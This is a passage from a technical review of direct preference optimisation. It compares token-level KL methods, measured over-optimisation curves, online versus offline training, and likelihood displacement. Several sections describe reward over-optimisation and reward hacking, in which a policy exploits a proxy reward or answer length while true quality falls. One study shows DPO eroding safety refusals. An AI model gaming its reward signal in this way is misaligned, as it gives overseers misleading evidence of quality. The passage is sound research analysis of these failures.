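| TDPO₂ | 67.3% | 4.92 |

TDPO₂ had the best accuracy and entropy, but the table is weaker evidence that token-level control increases diversity. DPO with forward KL has almost the same entropy as TDPO₁ without a separate term for each token, so the direction of the KL may explain most of that gain. Accuracy improves only with TDPO₂, which departs from the derivation by adding α and a stop-gradient, and the experiment did not separate their effects.

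On the film reviews, both versions reached a higher reward than DPO at the same KL divergence, and TDPO₂ kept the sequential KL more even between chosen and rejected answers. Zeng and colleagues published these results only as curves, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Raising α to between 1 and 5 controlled KL more tightly but made the reward harder to improve, and they settled on 0.5.

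### Learning which tokens to constrain

TDPO treats every position alike, although the sentiment of a film review may depend on a few adjectives. Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, multiply the KL penalty at each position by a mask value m(s):

maximise E[A_ref(s, z)] − β · m(s) · KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_ref(· | s)).

A small mask value lets the policy move freely at that position. In the solution βm(s) takes the place of β, so the same mask also multiplies the token's log ratio in the loss. The loss is −log σ(u − δ), where u is the DPO margin with weighted tokens:

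u = β Σ_t m_u(t) log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)] for the chosen answer, minus the same sum for the rejected answer.

δ is a difference between the two answers' token-level KLs, weighted by a second mask m_d. The derivation requires m_u = m_d, but Christopoulou and colleagues also tried learning the two separately.

A small network computes the mask from the reference model's internal activations. At each layer, it multiplies each token's activation vector by learned weights and replaces negative results with zero. A final step of the same kind combines the layers, so many mask values are exactly zero. A simpler variant, MaPO, computes the mask without learned weights, using the average size of the activations, standardised within each answer. Both methods use the mask only during training.

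The derivation divides by m(s), so m(s) cannot be exactly zero. Setting it to zero in the objective removes the penalty, so the policy can choose the best token every time. If the loss uses a shared mask, a zero removes the token from the loss, and the model learns nothing from the pair at that position.

Another problem with the published formula for δ is that it puts the policy first in the KL and reverses the sign. The loss therefore falls when the policy stays close to the reference model on chosen answers and moves away on rejected ones, the opposite of what TDPO₁ does. Christopoulou and colleagues write that their method reduces to TDPO when every mask value is 1, but the printed formula does not. If their code follows that formula, the comparison with TDPO tests the changed KL term as well as the masks.

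The results vary by task. Christopoulou and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and tested it on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. The average score was 7.22 before preference training, 5.74 after DPO, and 5.71 and 5.32 after the two versions of TDPO. The masked methods kept more of the model's original ability, averaging 6.25 to 6.65. These benchmarks do not measure how helpful the answers were, so a model that had learned less from the preferences could also have scored well.

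DPO solved 46.3% of HumanEval programming problems within 100 attempts, against 42.7% for SparsePO with a shared mask. On MBPP, which supplied the training problems, SparsePO led by 64.8% to 62.4%. A program either runs correctly or fails as a whole, so there may be few tokens that a mask can safely ignore. On summaries, SparsePO stayed closer to the reference texts at a similar level of diversity, but scored worse on a combined measure of faithfulness and diversity.

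### Giving important tokens more room

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, let β itself vary by position. Each token has its own β_t and a credit c_t = β/β_t, so a smaller β_t means more credit. With r̂_t for the token's share of the implicit reward, β log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)], the loss is

−log σ(Σ_t c_t r̂_t for the chosen answer − Σ_t c_t r̂_t for the rejected answer).

Setting every c_t to 1 gives DPO. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 16 units computes the credits. One input is the size of r̂_t, which indicates how much the token matters. The other is the entropy of the reference model's next-token distribution, because r̂_t is noisier when this entropy is high. Training uses plain DPO for the first 4% of steps. After that, the network recomputes the credits at every step, scaled to average 1 within each answer.

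Zhao and colleagues update the credits because the important tokens change as the model learns. Only 34% of the tokens with the highest credit early in training were still in the top fifth at the end. They also tested credits fixed at the end of the warm-up. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on pairs ranked by a reward model. Arena-Hard measures how often the model beats an older GPT-4 on difficult prompts, and MT-Bench gives answers in multi-turn conversations a score out of 10.

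| | DPO | Fixed credits | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 40.8% | 41.2% | 50.6% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 36.2% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| MT-Bench, score | 8.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 21% longer than DPO's, but length does not explain the whole gain, since the length-controlled win rate also rose, from 38.2% to 47.4%. A stronger reason for doubt is Se-DPO's lower score on MT-Bench, which was 7.4 against 8.0 for DPO when a different model ranked the pairs. Se-DPO scored lowest in mathematics (3.9), reasoning (4.5) and coding (4.6), and above 9 in writing and role play. Judges may be overrating its answers because of their style, but without DPO's category scores it is unclear which abilities declined.

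Se-DPO's credits also do not match the theory behind them. When each position has its own β_t, the solution to the objective gives a token reward of β_t times the log ratio, plus a normalising term. If β = 0.1, a token with β_t = 0.2 should therefore have a weight of 2 in the loss, and one with β_t = 0.05 a weight of 0.5. Se-DPO assigns the reverse, 0.5 and 2. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normalising terms no longer cancel between the two answers and call their loss an approximation, but this does not explain the inversion. SparsePO's weights do follow the formula, so tokens with a tighter constraint get a larger weight.

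Se-DPO is therefore easier to understand as a way of weighting tokens than as a set of KL constraints. Tokens with more credit get larger updates, which fits the aim of letting important tokens move further. TDPO₂, by contrast, restrains positions in rejected answers as they drift from the reference model. If Se-DPO's network gives more credit to tokens that have already moved far, it could amplify the extreme changes that Liu and colleagues found. Scaling the credits and using entropy as an input may limit this, but Zhao and colleagues do not report the distribution of token log ratios needed to check.

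### The cost of comparing whole vocabularies

Yin and colleagues work out what an exact token-level KL requires for the Gemma models, which have an unusually large vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. For an input of 1,024 tokens, one model produces some 262 million probabilities, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. At two bytes each, they take up half a gigabyte.

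DPO also computes scores for the whole vocabulary, but it needs to keep only the log probability of each token that appears in the answer. Developers can compute the reference model's total log probability for each answer once before training, then unload the model. TDPO needs the reference model's full distribution at every position. Storing those distributions for 60,000 pairs of 1,024-token answers would take about 63 terabytes, so in practice the reference model stays in memory and runs at every training step. SparsePO also needs these full distributions, along with the reference model's activations.

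Token-level constraints add noticeable but not prohibitive overhead. Yin and colleagues' method, which compares a small set of internal features instead of full next-token distributions, used 17.6% less computation than TDPO₂. Se-DPO also avoids the full comparison, since it needs only the entropy of the reference distribution at each position. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with it took 6.9% longer than with DPO.

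### Were the methods tested across KL budgets?

Most of these results are win rates, benchmark scores or measures of diversity at one setting. A test for over-optimisation would vary the strength of the constraint, measure how far each policy moved, and check whether true quality fell as the training objective kept improving. The experiments went only part of the way:

| Method | Strengths tested | Was KL measured? | How the sweep judged quality |
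|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β from 0.1 to 0.005 | No, only token log ratios | Length-controlled win rate |
| TDPO | α from 0.5 to 5, at β = 0.1 | Yes, on film reviews | Sentiment classifier |
| SparsePO | β from 0.01 to 20 | Yes, on film reviews | Sentiment classifier |
| Se-DPO | No sweep, one β per model | No | – |

Christopoulou and colleagues ran the widest sweep, and their results only partly support finer control. SparsePO policies moved much further from the reference model than the others, with little or no loss of reward but no clear gain. MaPO did best at moderate KL. TDPO₂ reached no higher reward than TDPO₁, contrary to the original TDPO experiments, though those used a different α. Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that limiting divergence, per answer or per token, does not guarantee a better reward. Their film-review task is an easy case because the same classifier labelled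 the training pairs and scored the final answers, as in the DPO paper.

Liu and colleagues swept β on a more realistic task, and their results show that comparing methods at a single β can mislead. ORPO, which uses no reference model, had appeared to beat DPO, with a win rate of 14.7% against 13.4% for DPO at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, DPO reached 16.3%. The best β also depends on the reference model. When Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the best β was 1.0 and the win rate rose to 20.3%. Zhao and colleagues took their DPO settings from an earlier paper, so some of Se-DPO's lead could come from suboptimal settings for DPO.

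## Does quality still fall when the KL constraint is in place?

Even with the KL constraint in place, experiments with both reinforcement learning and direct alignment methods find that quality first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. The constraint limits how far the policy moves, but whether the policy stops before quality declines depends on β, the length of training and the amount of data. The usual training metrics do not show when quality has peaked.

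### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured the decline with the gold and proxy reward models described earlier. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy in two ways, PPO and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's parameters. A larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence between the kept answers and the policy's ordinary answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

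Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure gold reward from the starting policy's average. Each method then has its own formula (the paper writes α and β for a and b):

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Peak | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| All gains lost | d = a/b | d = e^(a/b) |

By these formulas, the gains from best-of-n sampling fall to zero at four times the KL divergence at which they peak, and the gains from reinforcement learning do so at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

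Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance, and training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons was no better than training for one. Policy size hardly mattered. With the same proxy, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

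One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Single questions do not follow the average curve, though, and the gold model makes mistakes too. At n = 30,000, the selected answer described a pothole, and its gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

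Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in gold reward. More optimisation therefore still raises the gold reward on average, by half as much as it raises the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike the proxy's training data, where its errors are no longer random. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, a proxy may keep rewarding extra length after it has stopped improving the answers. They inferred this from the shape of the curves and did not test it directly.

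### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, an effect they call "akin to early stopping". At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider.

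If this holds generally, the penalty protects only by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model. Lowering β shifts the policy's stopping point from before the peak in gold reward to after it, but a developer could get the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping at the right time.

The researchers saw some evidence that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings. Even without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of the KL divergence. This indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but the researchers did not know why.

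### How large a KL budget can the data support?

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The dataset compares M pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of K, the average gain in gold reward is then at most

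σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum reflects how far the policy can move. A policy that stays within 2 nats can gain at most 2σ, and one that stays within 8 nats at most 4σ, which matches the square-root rise in the earlier curves. The second term reflects how much information the comparisons provide. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many random draws exceeds the average by a limited amount. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), a larger KL budget brings no further gain, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

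The bound is a ceiling, and it does not show that quality must fall beyond it. A policy that used the data perfectly would just stop improving. The bound also does not give a usable value for K, because nobody knows p for real data.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. With M as the number of comparisons, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for the smallest proxy, against 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. √(log M) fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels. Under either logarithmic formula, each further gain requires multiplying the data. But these experiments only selected or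 reweighted answers from a fixed model, and training a policy increases KL much faster. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling both to reach the peak and to fall from it.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct alignment methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found much the same curve for them. They compared DPO and IPO with SLiC, whose loss, max(0, 1 − βh), has no gradient once the margin βh reaches 1.

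The experiments used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the TL;DR dataset of 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each combination of loss and model size was trained at each of seven values of β for one epoch (one pass through the data), with four checkpoints along the way. For 256 held-out posts, GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy's summary with a human-written one.

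Under all three losses, relaxing the KL constraint raised the summaries' win rate up to a point, but the win rate fell as KL divergence increased further. Quality also peaked during training. With wide KL budgets, most runs did best after only a quarter of the epoch, or some 23,000 pairs, and then declined while KL divergence kept growing.

The 1-billion-parameter model fared worst. At the same β, it moved much further from the reference model than the larger models did, and it began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO its quality declined little or not at all.

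IPO's advantage fits the theoretical argument that its loss enforces the constraint better than DPO's. SLiC also has a finite target but behaved like DPO, so IPO's advantage may come from pulling the margin back when it overshoots, though no experiment isolated this. IPO also ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β, so some of its runs may not have gone far enough for quality to decline.

Rafailov and colleagues then fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their data, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues had used that quadratic for best-of-n sampling. The data therefore support a win rate that rises to a single peak and then falls as d increases, but they are not enough to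 choose between these two formulas.

The experiments were narrow, using old, small models and mostly one task. A win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between checkpoints mean little. GPT-4's bias towards long answers may have exaggerated the early rise, but it explains the fall poorly, since answers usually get longer during training. The same rise and fall also appeared with DPO and SLiC on a second model and dataset, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Anthropic's dialogue data.

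### Is length the cause?

Answer length is the best-known feature that DPO exploits, so Rafailov and colleagues tested whether controlling it would stop the decline. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the length penalty that Park and colleagues had added to DPO. The penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, possibly more steeply than without the penalty. The penalised model had higher win rates after a correction for length, but at low KL divergence it did worse than the model trained with ordinary DPO.

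Rafailov and colleagues also measured how closely the implicit reward tracked length in answers that the trained policies wrote. For each model size and checkpoint, they regressed the log ratio of policy to reference probability on the number of tokens. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger models. At every model size, it also explained more under tight KL budgets than under wide ones. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected answers.

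Length is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because quality fell under wide KL budgets, where the implicit reward depended less on length. However, the regression only measures how well length predicts the implicit reward, so a policy with a wide budget could still write longer answers overall.

### Larger models and other data

The rise and fall has since appeared in newer models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on UltraFeedback and tracked each model's win rate against its own starting point on AlpacaEval 2. All three improved over the first few epochs and then fell significantly.

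Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, also used the Reddit summaries, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO at β = 0.01. Its win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The initial gain was barely larger than the margin of error, and by the end the model was clearly worse than when it started. They tested DPO only at this value of β, which sets a weak constraint, so the experiment does not show whether a tighter constraint would have prevented the decline.

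A much larger model can also fail. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* describes training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO at β = 0.05.

The paper, published in 2025, reports that in one setting the trained model ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself, and the researchers had to raise β to 0.2. This is a single incident rather than a measured curve, but it shows that model size alone does not make a weak constraint safe. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that handle images as well as text. Larger models hacked the reward less, but the best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward, still did so in 11.9% of cases.

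Quality peaked after a tenth of an epoch in Park and colleagues' dialogue experiment, a quarter of an epoch in the Pythia experiments, and several epochs on UltraFeedback. The experiments used different learning rates, datasets and values of β, so a fixed rule such as "stop after one epoch" has little support.

The effect of model size is also not fully settled. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews the evidence and still relies on the same two results. Gao and colleagues found that policy size has a weak effect, while Rafailov and colleagues found that models with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimise less than models with 1 billion. These results are compatible, because Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy but kept the reward model fixed. In DPO the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and larger reward models did reduce over-optimisation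 in the earlier experiments. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying the size of the policy and the reward model separately within DPO.

### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

DPO usually trains offline, on a fixed set of answers. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers and a preference model labels them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two using the same IPO loss. An 11-billion-parameter gold model labelled four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The researchers trained the offline policies directly on these labels. They also used the labels to train a proxy preference model, which then labelled the online policies' answers. Most policies and proxies had 770 million parameters.

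Quality rose and then fell on all four datasets with both online and offline training, so IPO's resistance to over-optimisation in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model is not a general property of the loss. Online training did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset, with the largest differences on summaries and helpfulness. Gao and colleagues had warned against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, but the comparison of peaks does not depend on KL. The offline results came from a sweep over learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the online runs used one fixed setting, so poor tuning of the offline method is unlikely to explain the gap.

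Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Coverage.** They saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This helped little, except on the chat dataset.
- **Answer quality.** They trained offline on pairs written by the final, much better online policy. The result was only slightly better than the starting model.
- **Policy size.** They enlarged the policies to 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap narrowed slowly but did not close.

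Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. This suggests that a policy learns most from answers it is currently likely to write, which a fixed dataset can provide only at the start of training.

Online training still over-optimises because its proxy goes out of date. The proxy's agreement with the gold model declined as the policy moved away from the original data. This is more direct evidence for the explanation Gao and colleagues inferred from their curves.

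Developers can respond by collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. It predicts that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold reward, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later work that fits it, in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but each round helped less than the one before.

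### Why the training metrics give no warning

During DPO training, developers can easily monitor the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward ranks the chosen answer higher. Rafailov and colleagues compared both measures with win rate. Accuracy had little or no relation to win rate for DPO and SLiC. It had a weak positive relation for IPO, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relation disappeared among checkpoints of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did.

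Tang and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between ranking accuracy and answer quality. Their offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while their online policies wrote better answers but ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues also saw accuracy and quality diverge when they varied β, with ranking accuracy still rising after the win rate had begun to fall.

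This is because loss and accuracy depend on the relative probabilities of two answers, usually written by somebody else, while win rate depends on what the policy itself writes. Neither loss nor accuracy measures probability that moves to answers outside the dataset, which is the gap in DPO's constraint described earlier. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that many different policies can reach the same minimum loss.

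Early stopping commonly keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, but Barla and colleagues found that this selected a suboptimal one. Better reward models do not necessarily prevent over-optimisation either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that reason in writing before giving a score. They beat simpler ones on validation data, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

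KL divergence is more informative than loss or accuracy because it shows how far the policy has moved. But the distance at which quality peaks varies with the method, the reward model and the data, so a KL value is hard to interpret without measuring quality at several distances in the same set-up. This requires saving checkpoints, generating answers from each and having people or a separate model judge them.

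## Why does the DPO loss permit bad solutions?

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can improve while both answers in a pair become less likely. With β = 0.1, if the chosen answer has a log ratio of +2 and the rejected answer −3, the gap h is 5 and the loss is 0.474. Log ratios of −8 and −13 give the same gap and the same loss. In the first case, the chosen answer is about seven times as likely as under the reference model. In the second, it is about 3,000 times less likely, and the rejected answer about 440,000 times less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, the probability removed from these two answers must go to other answers, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

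Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this likelihood underdetermination. They add that DPO has no mechanism for reversing a fall in the likelihood of both answers. After fine-tuning, both answers are far more likely than meaningless text, so general disturbance to the model tends to make them less likely. Once the gap between the two answers is wide enough, the loss does little to raise their likelihoods again.

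Lowering the probability of one long answer frees almost no probability for others. For example, a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a 50% probability has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. But a language model uses the same parameters for every text, so an update that makes one answer much less likely can do the same to many similar answers, which together may hold most of the probability.

### Many policies with the same loss

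Rafailov and colleagues state the problem in general form in their 2024 paper on over-optimisation. They use vectors with one entry for every possible combination of prompt and answer. Each preference pair becomes a query vector q, with +1 at the chosen answer, −1 at the rejected answer and 0 everywhere else. The policy becomes a vector v of log ratios, so q·v is the gap h for that pair. The loss is a sum of terms that depend only on these products.

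The query vectors form the rows of a matrix Q. Any change u to the log ratios with Qu = 0 leaves every gap unchanged, and these changes make up the null space of Q. The matrix has one row per preference pair but one column for every possible answer to every prompt, so its null space is very large.

The paper's proposition, adapted from earlier work, has two conditions:

- The null space contains a non-zero change that affects only answers in the dataset.
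- Every prompt has at least one possible answer that is missing from the dataset.

If both hold, infinitely many policies minimise the loss while giving probability to out-of-distribution answers. The proof starts from a policy that minimises the loss, applies a change from the null space that makes some dataset answers less likely, and moves the freed probability to an answer outside the dataset.

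The simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains only two comparisons. One rater preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.0005, 0.0005, 0.999) are therefore both optimal, although the second policy almost always gives the third answer, which no rater compared with anything.

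A single preference pair meets the first condition, since lowering both log ratios by the same amount doesn't change the gap between them. Rafailov and colleagues call this condition the harder one and use conflicting preferences to meet it, but the conflict matters because it gives the DPO loss a minimum at a finite gap. IPO's loss has such a minimum even with a single, consistent label, so one pair is enough for the proposition to apply to IPO.

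*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by constructing cases in which policies trained with DPO or IPO have unbounded reverse KL. The constraint applies only on the data distribution, so it guarantees little where the reference model covers the possible answers poorly. The paper also argues that DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the implicit reward is correct for every possible answer, which no finite dataset can ensure.

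The loss allows bad solutions, but training might still avoid them. Rafailov and colleagues tested this in a toy problem small enough to track the probability of every answer. Each answer was one of 27 paths through a tree with three options at each of three steps. They fine-tuned a small recurrent network on three paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of those paths. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

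All three methods moved a large share of the probability to paths outside the training data, usually to only a few of them, and the paths in the preference pair often became much less likely. The trends were similar at all three values of β. DPO's results were noisy, and although the chosen path kept much of its probability in one run, three repeats gave different outcomes. One would expect this variation if the loss does not determine the outcome, which then depends on chance. The experiment deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, so it is weak evidence of how much probability a real language model would misplace.

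### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where training reduces the loss but also reduces the average log probability of the chosen answers. They call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Pipano and colleagues cite eleven papers that report the probabilities of both answers in a pair falling together.

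They trained three models on one prompt at a time to find out how little it takes to make the chosen answer less likely. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer in the pair was a single token. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over runs with up to ten different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
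|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no", but also "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "maybe", "no" and "never" |

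Even the largest fall here, in Llama's "Yes over No" runs, was mostly harmless, because the tokens that gained probability differed from "Yes" only in capitalisation or a leading space. The harmful falls occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning.

A language model computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and each token's logit is the dot product of that vector and the token's own vector. A DPO update moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the components they share mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning.

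In an invented example, each word has a vector of two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how emphatic. Let the chosen token "No" be (2, −1), the rejected token "Never" (2.5, 1) and a third token "Yes" (−2, −1). "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −2), which points towards less emphasis and slightly less negativity. Moving the hidden vector one step in that direction raises the logit of "No" by 1, lowers that of "Never" by 3.25 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. If the three words started at 85%, 5% and 10%, "No" falls to 53% and "Yes" rises to 46%. The loss still improves, because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened. Razin and colleagues prove that in the single-token case the chosen token cannot lose probability if the hidden vector stays fixed.

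For longer answers, their theory leads to a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H be the sum of the hidden vectors at every position in an answer. The score is

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − ‖H(chosen)‖².

They computed the score for pairs from UltraFeedback, then trained models on sets of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen answers lost, and in the sets with the lowest scores the chosen answers gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a cause, did not predict displacement. But the score partly reflects length, because it tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer.

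Their most worrying result came from training meant only to make models refuse unsafe requests. The researchers took two chat models that already refused most such requests, had each write two answers per request, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell similarly.

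A pair of refusals contains no information about whether to refuse, so this dataset was poorly suited to its purpose. But it came from a standard procedure, and anyone who trains an already well-behaved model on its own answers could produce a similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them.

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, since DPO improves models there. It may do more harm in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several papers in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and notes that few answers to such problems are correct, so probability that leaves a correct solution is likely to move to a wrong one.

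### Falling probability can accompany improvement

Some loss of probability is to be expected even when training goes well. In the usual pipeline, the reference model has already learned from the chosen answers through supervised fine-tuning, so these answers resemble its own samples. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log ratio over the chosen answers is then roughly

E[log π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

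which is minus the forward KL. It starts at zero and cannot rise above zero, so any movement away from the reference model lowers it.

They used this average to measure how far each of their Pythia models had moved, and compared that distance with win rate. As the held-out chosen answers became less likely, the win rate first rose and then fell, giving the same hump-shaped curve as before. They conclude that falling likelihoods are not always a problem and are even necessary for improvement. The claim that they are necessary holds only to the extent that the approximation does. If the chosen answers came from a much better writer than the reference model, a policy could improve while making them more likely. The argument also does not cover where the lost probability goes, which determines whether displacement is benign or catastrophic.

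Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, at six settings each, and used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers with those of other chatbots. Models performed best when they gave the chosen answers an intermediate likelihood. A quadratic curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. Models that gave the chosen answers higher likelihoods recalled facts better but wrote less varied answers.

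Shi and colleagues also propose two warning signs of declining quality, which would be useful because loss and ranking accuracy don't reveal it. Both use the ten most probable tokens at each position. With DPO and IPO, the entropy among these ten tokens rose and then began to fall, often at about the point where quality peaked. With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank as quality declined. The evidence is limited to models from one company, and a closed reward model scored quality, so its errors could have affected the results.

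### Adding what the loss leaves out

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised loss on the chosen answers, −λ log π(y_w | x), which rewards the policy for keeping them likely. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron did this. In Shi and colleagues' own DPO experiments, the term had little effect on quality when it left the likelihood of the chosen answers unchanged. When it changed the likelihood, it could push it past the level that was best for quality. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that a supervised term prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering the data did.

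A supervised loss always pushes the chosen answer up. Im and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on normalised rewards, instead try to hold the pair's combined probability steady. Let π̄(y | x) be the answer's probability raised to the power 1/length, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They add the penalty

λ (log {[π̄(y_w | x) + π̄(y_l | x)] / [π̄_ref(y_w | x) + π̄_ref(y_l | x)]})²

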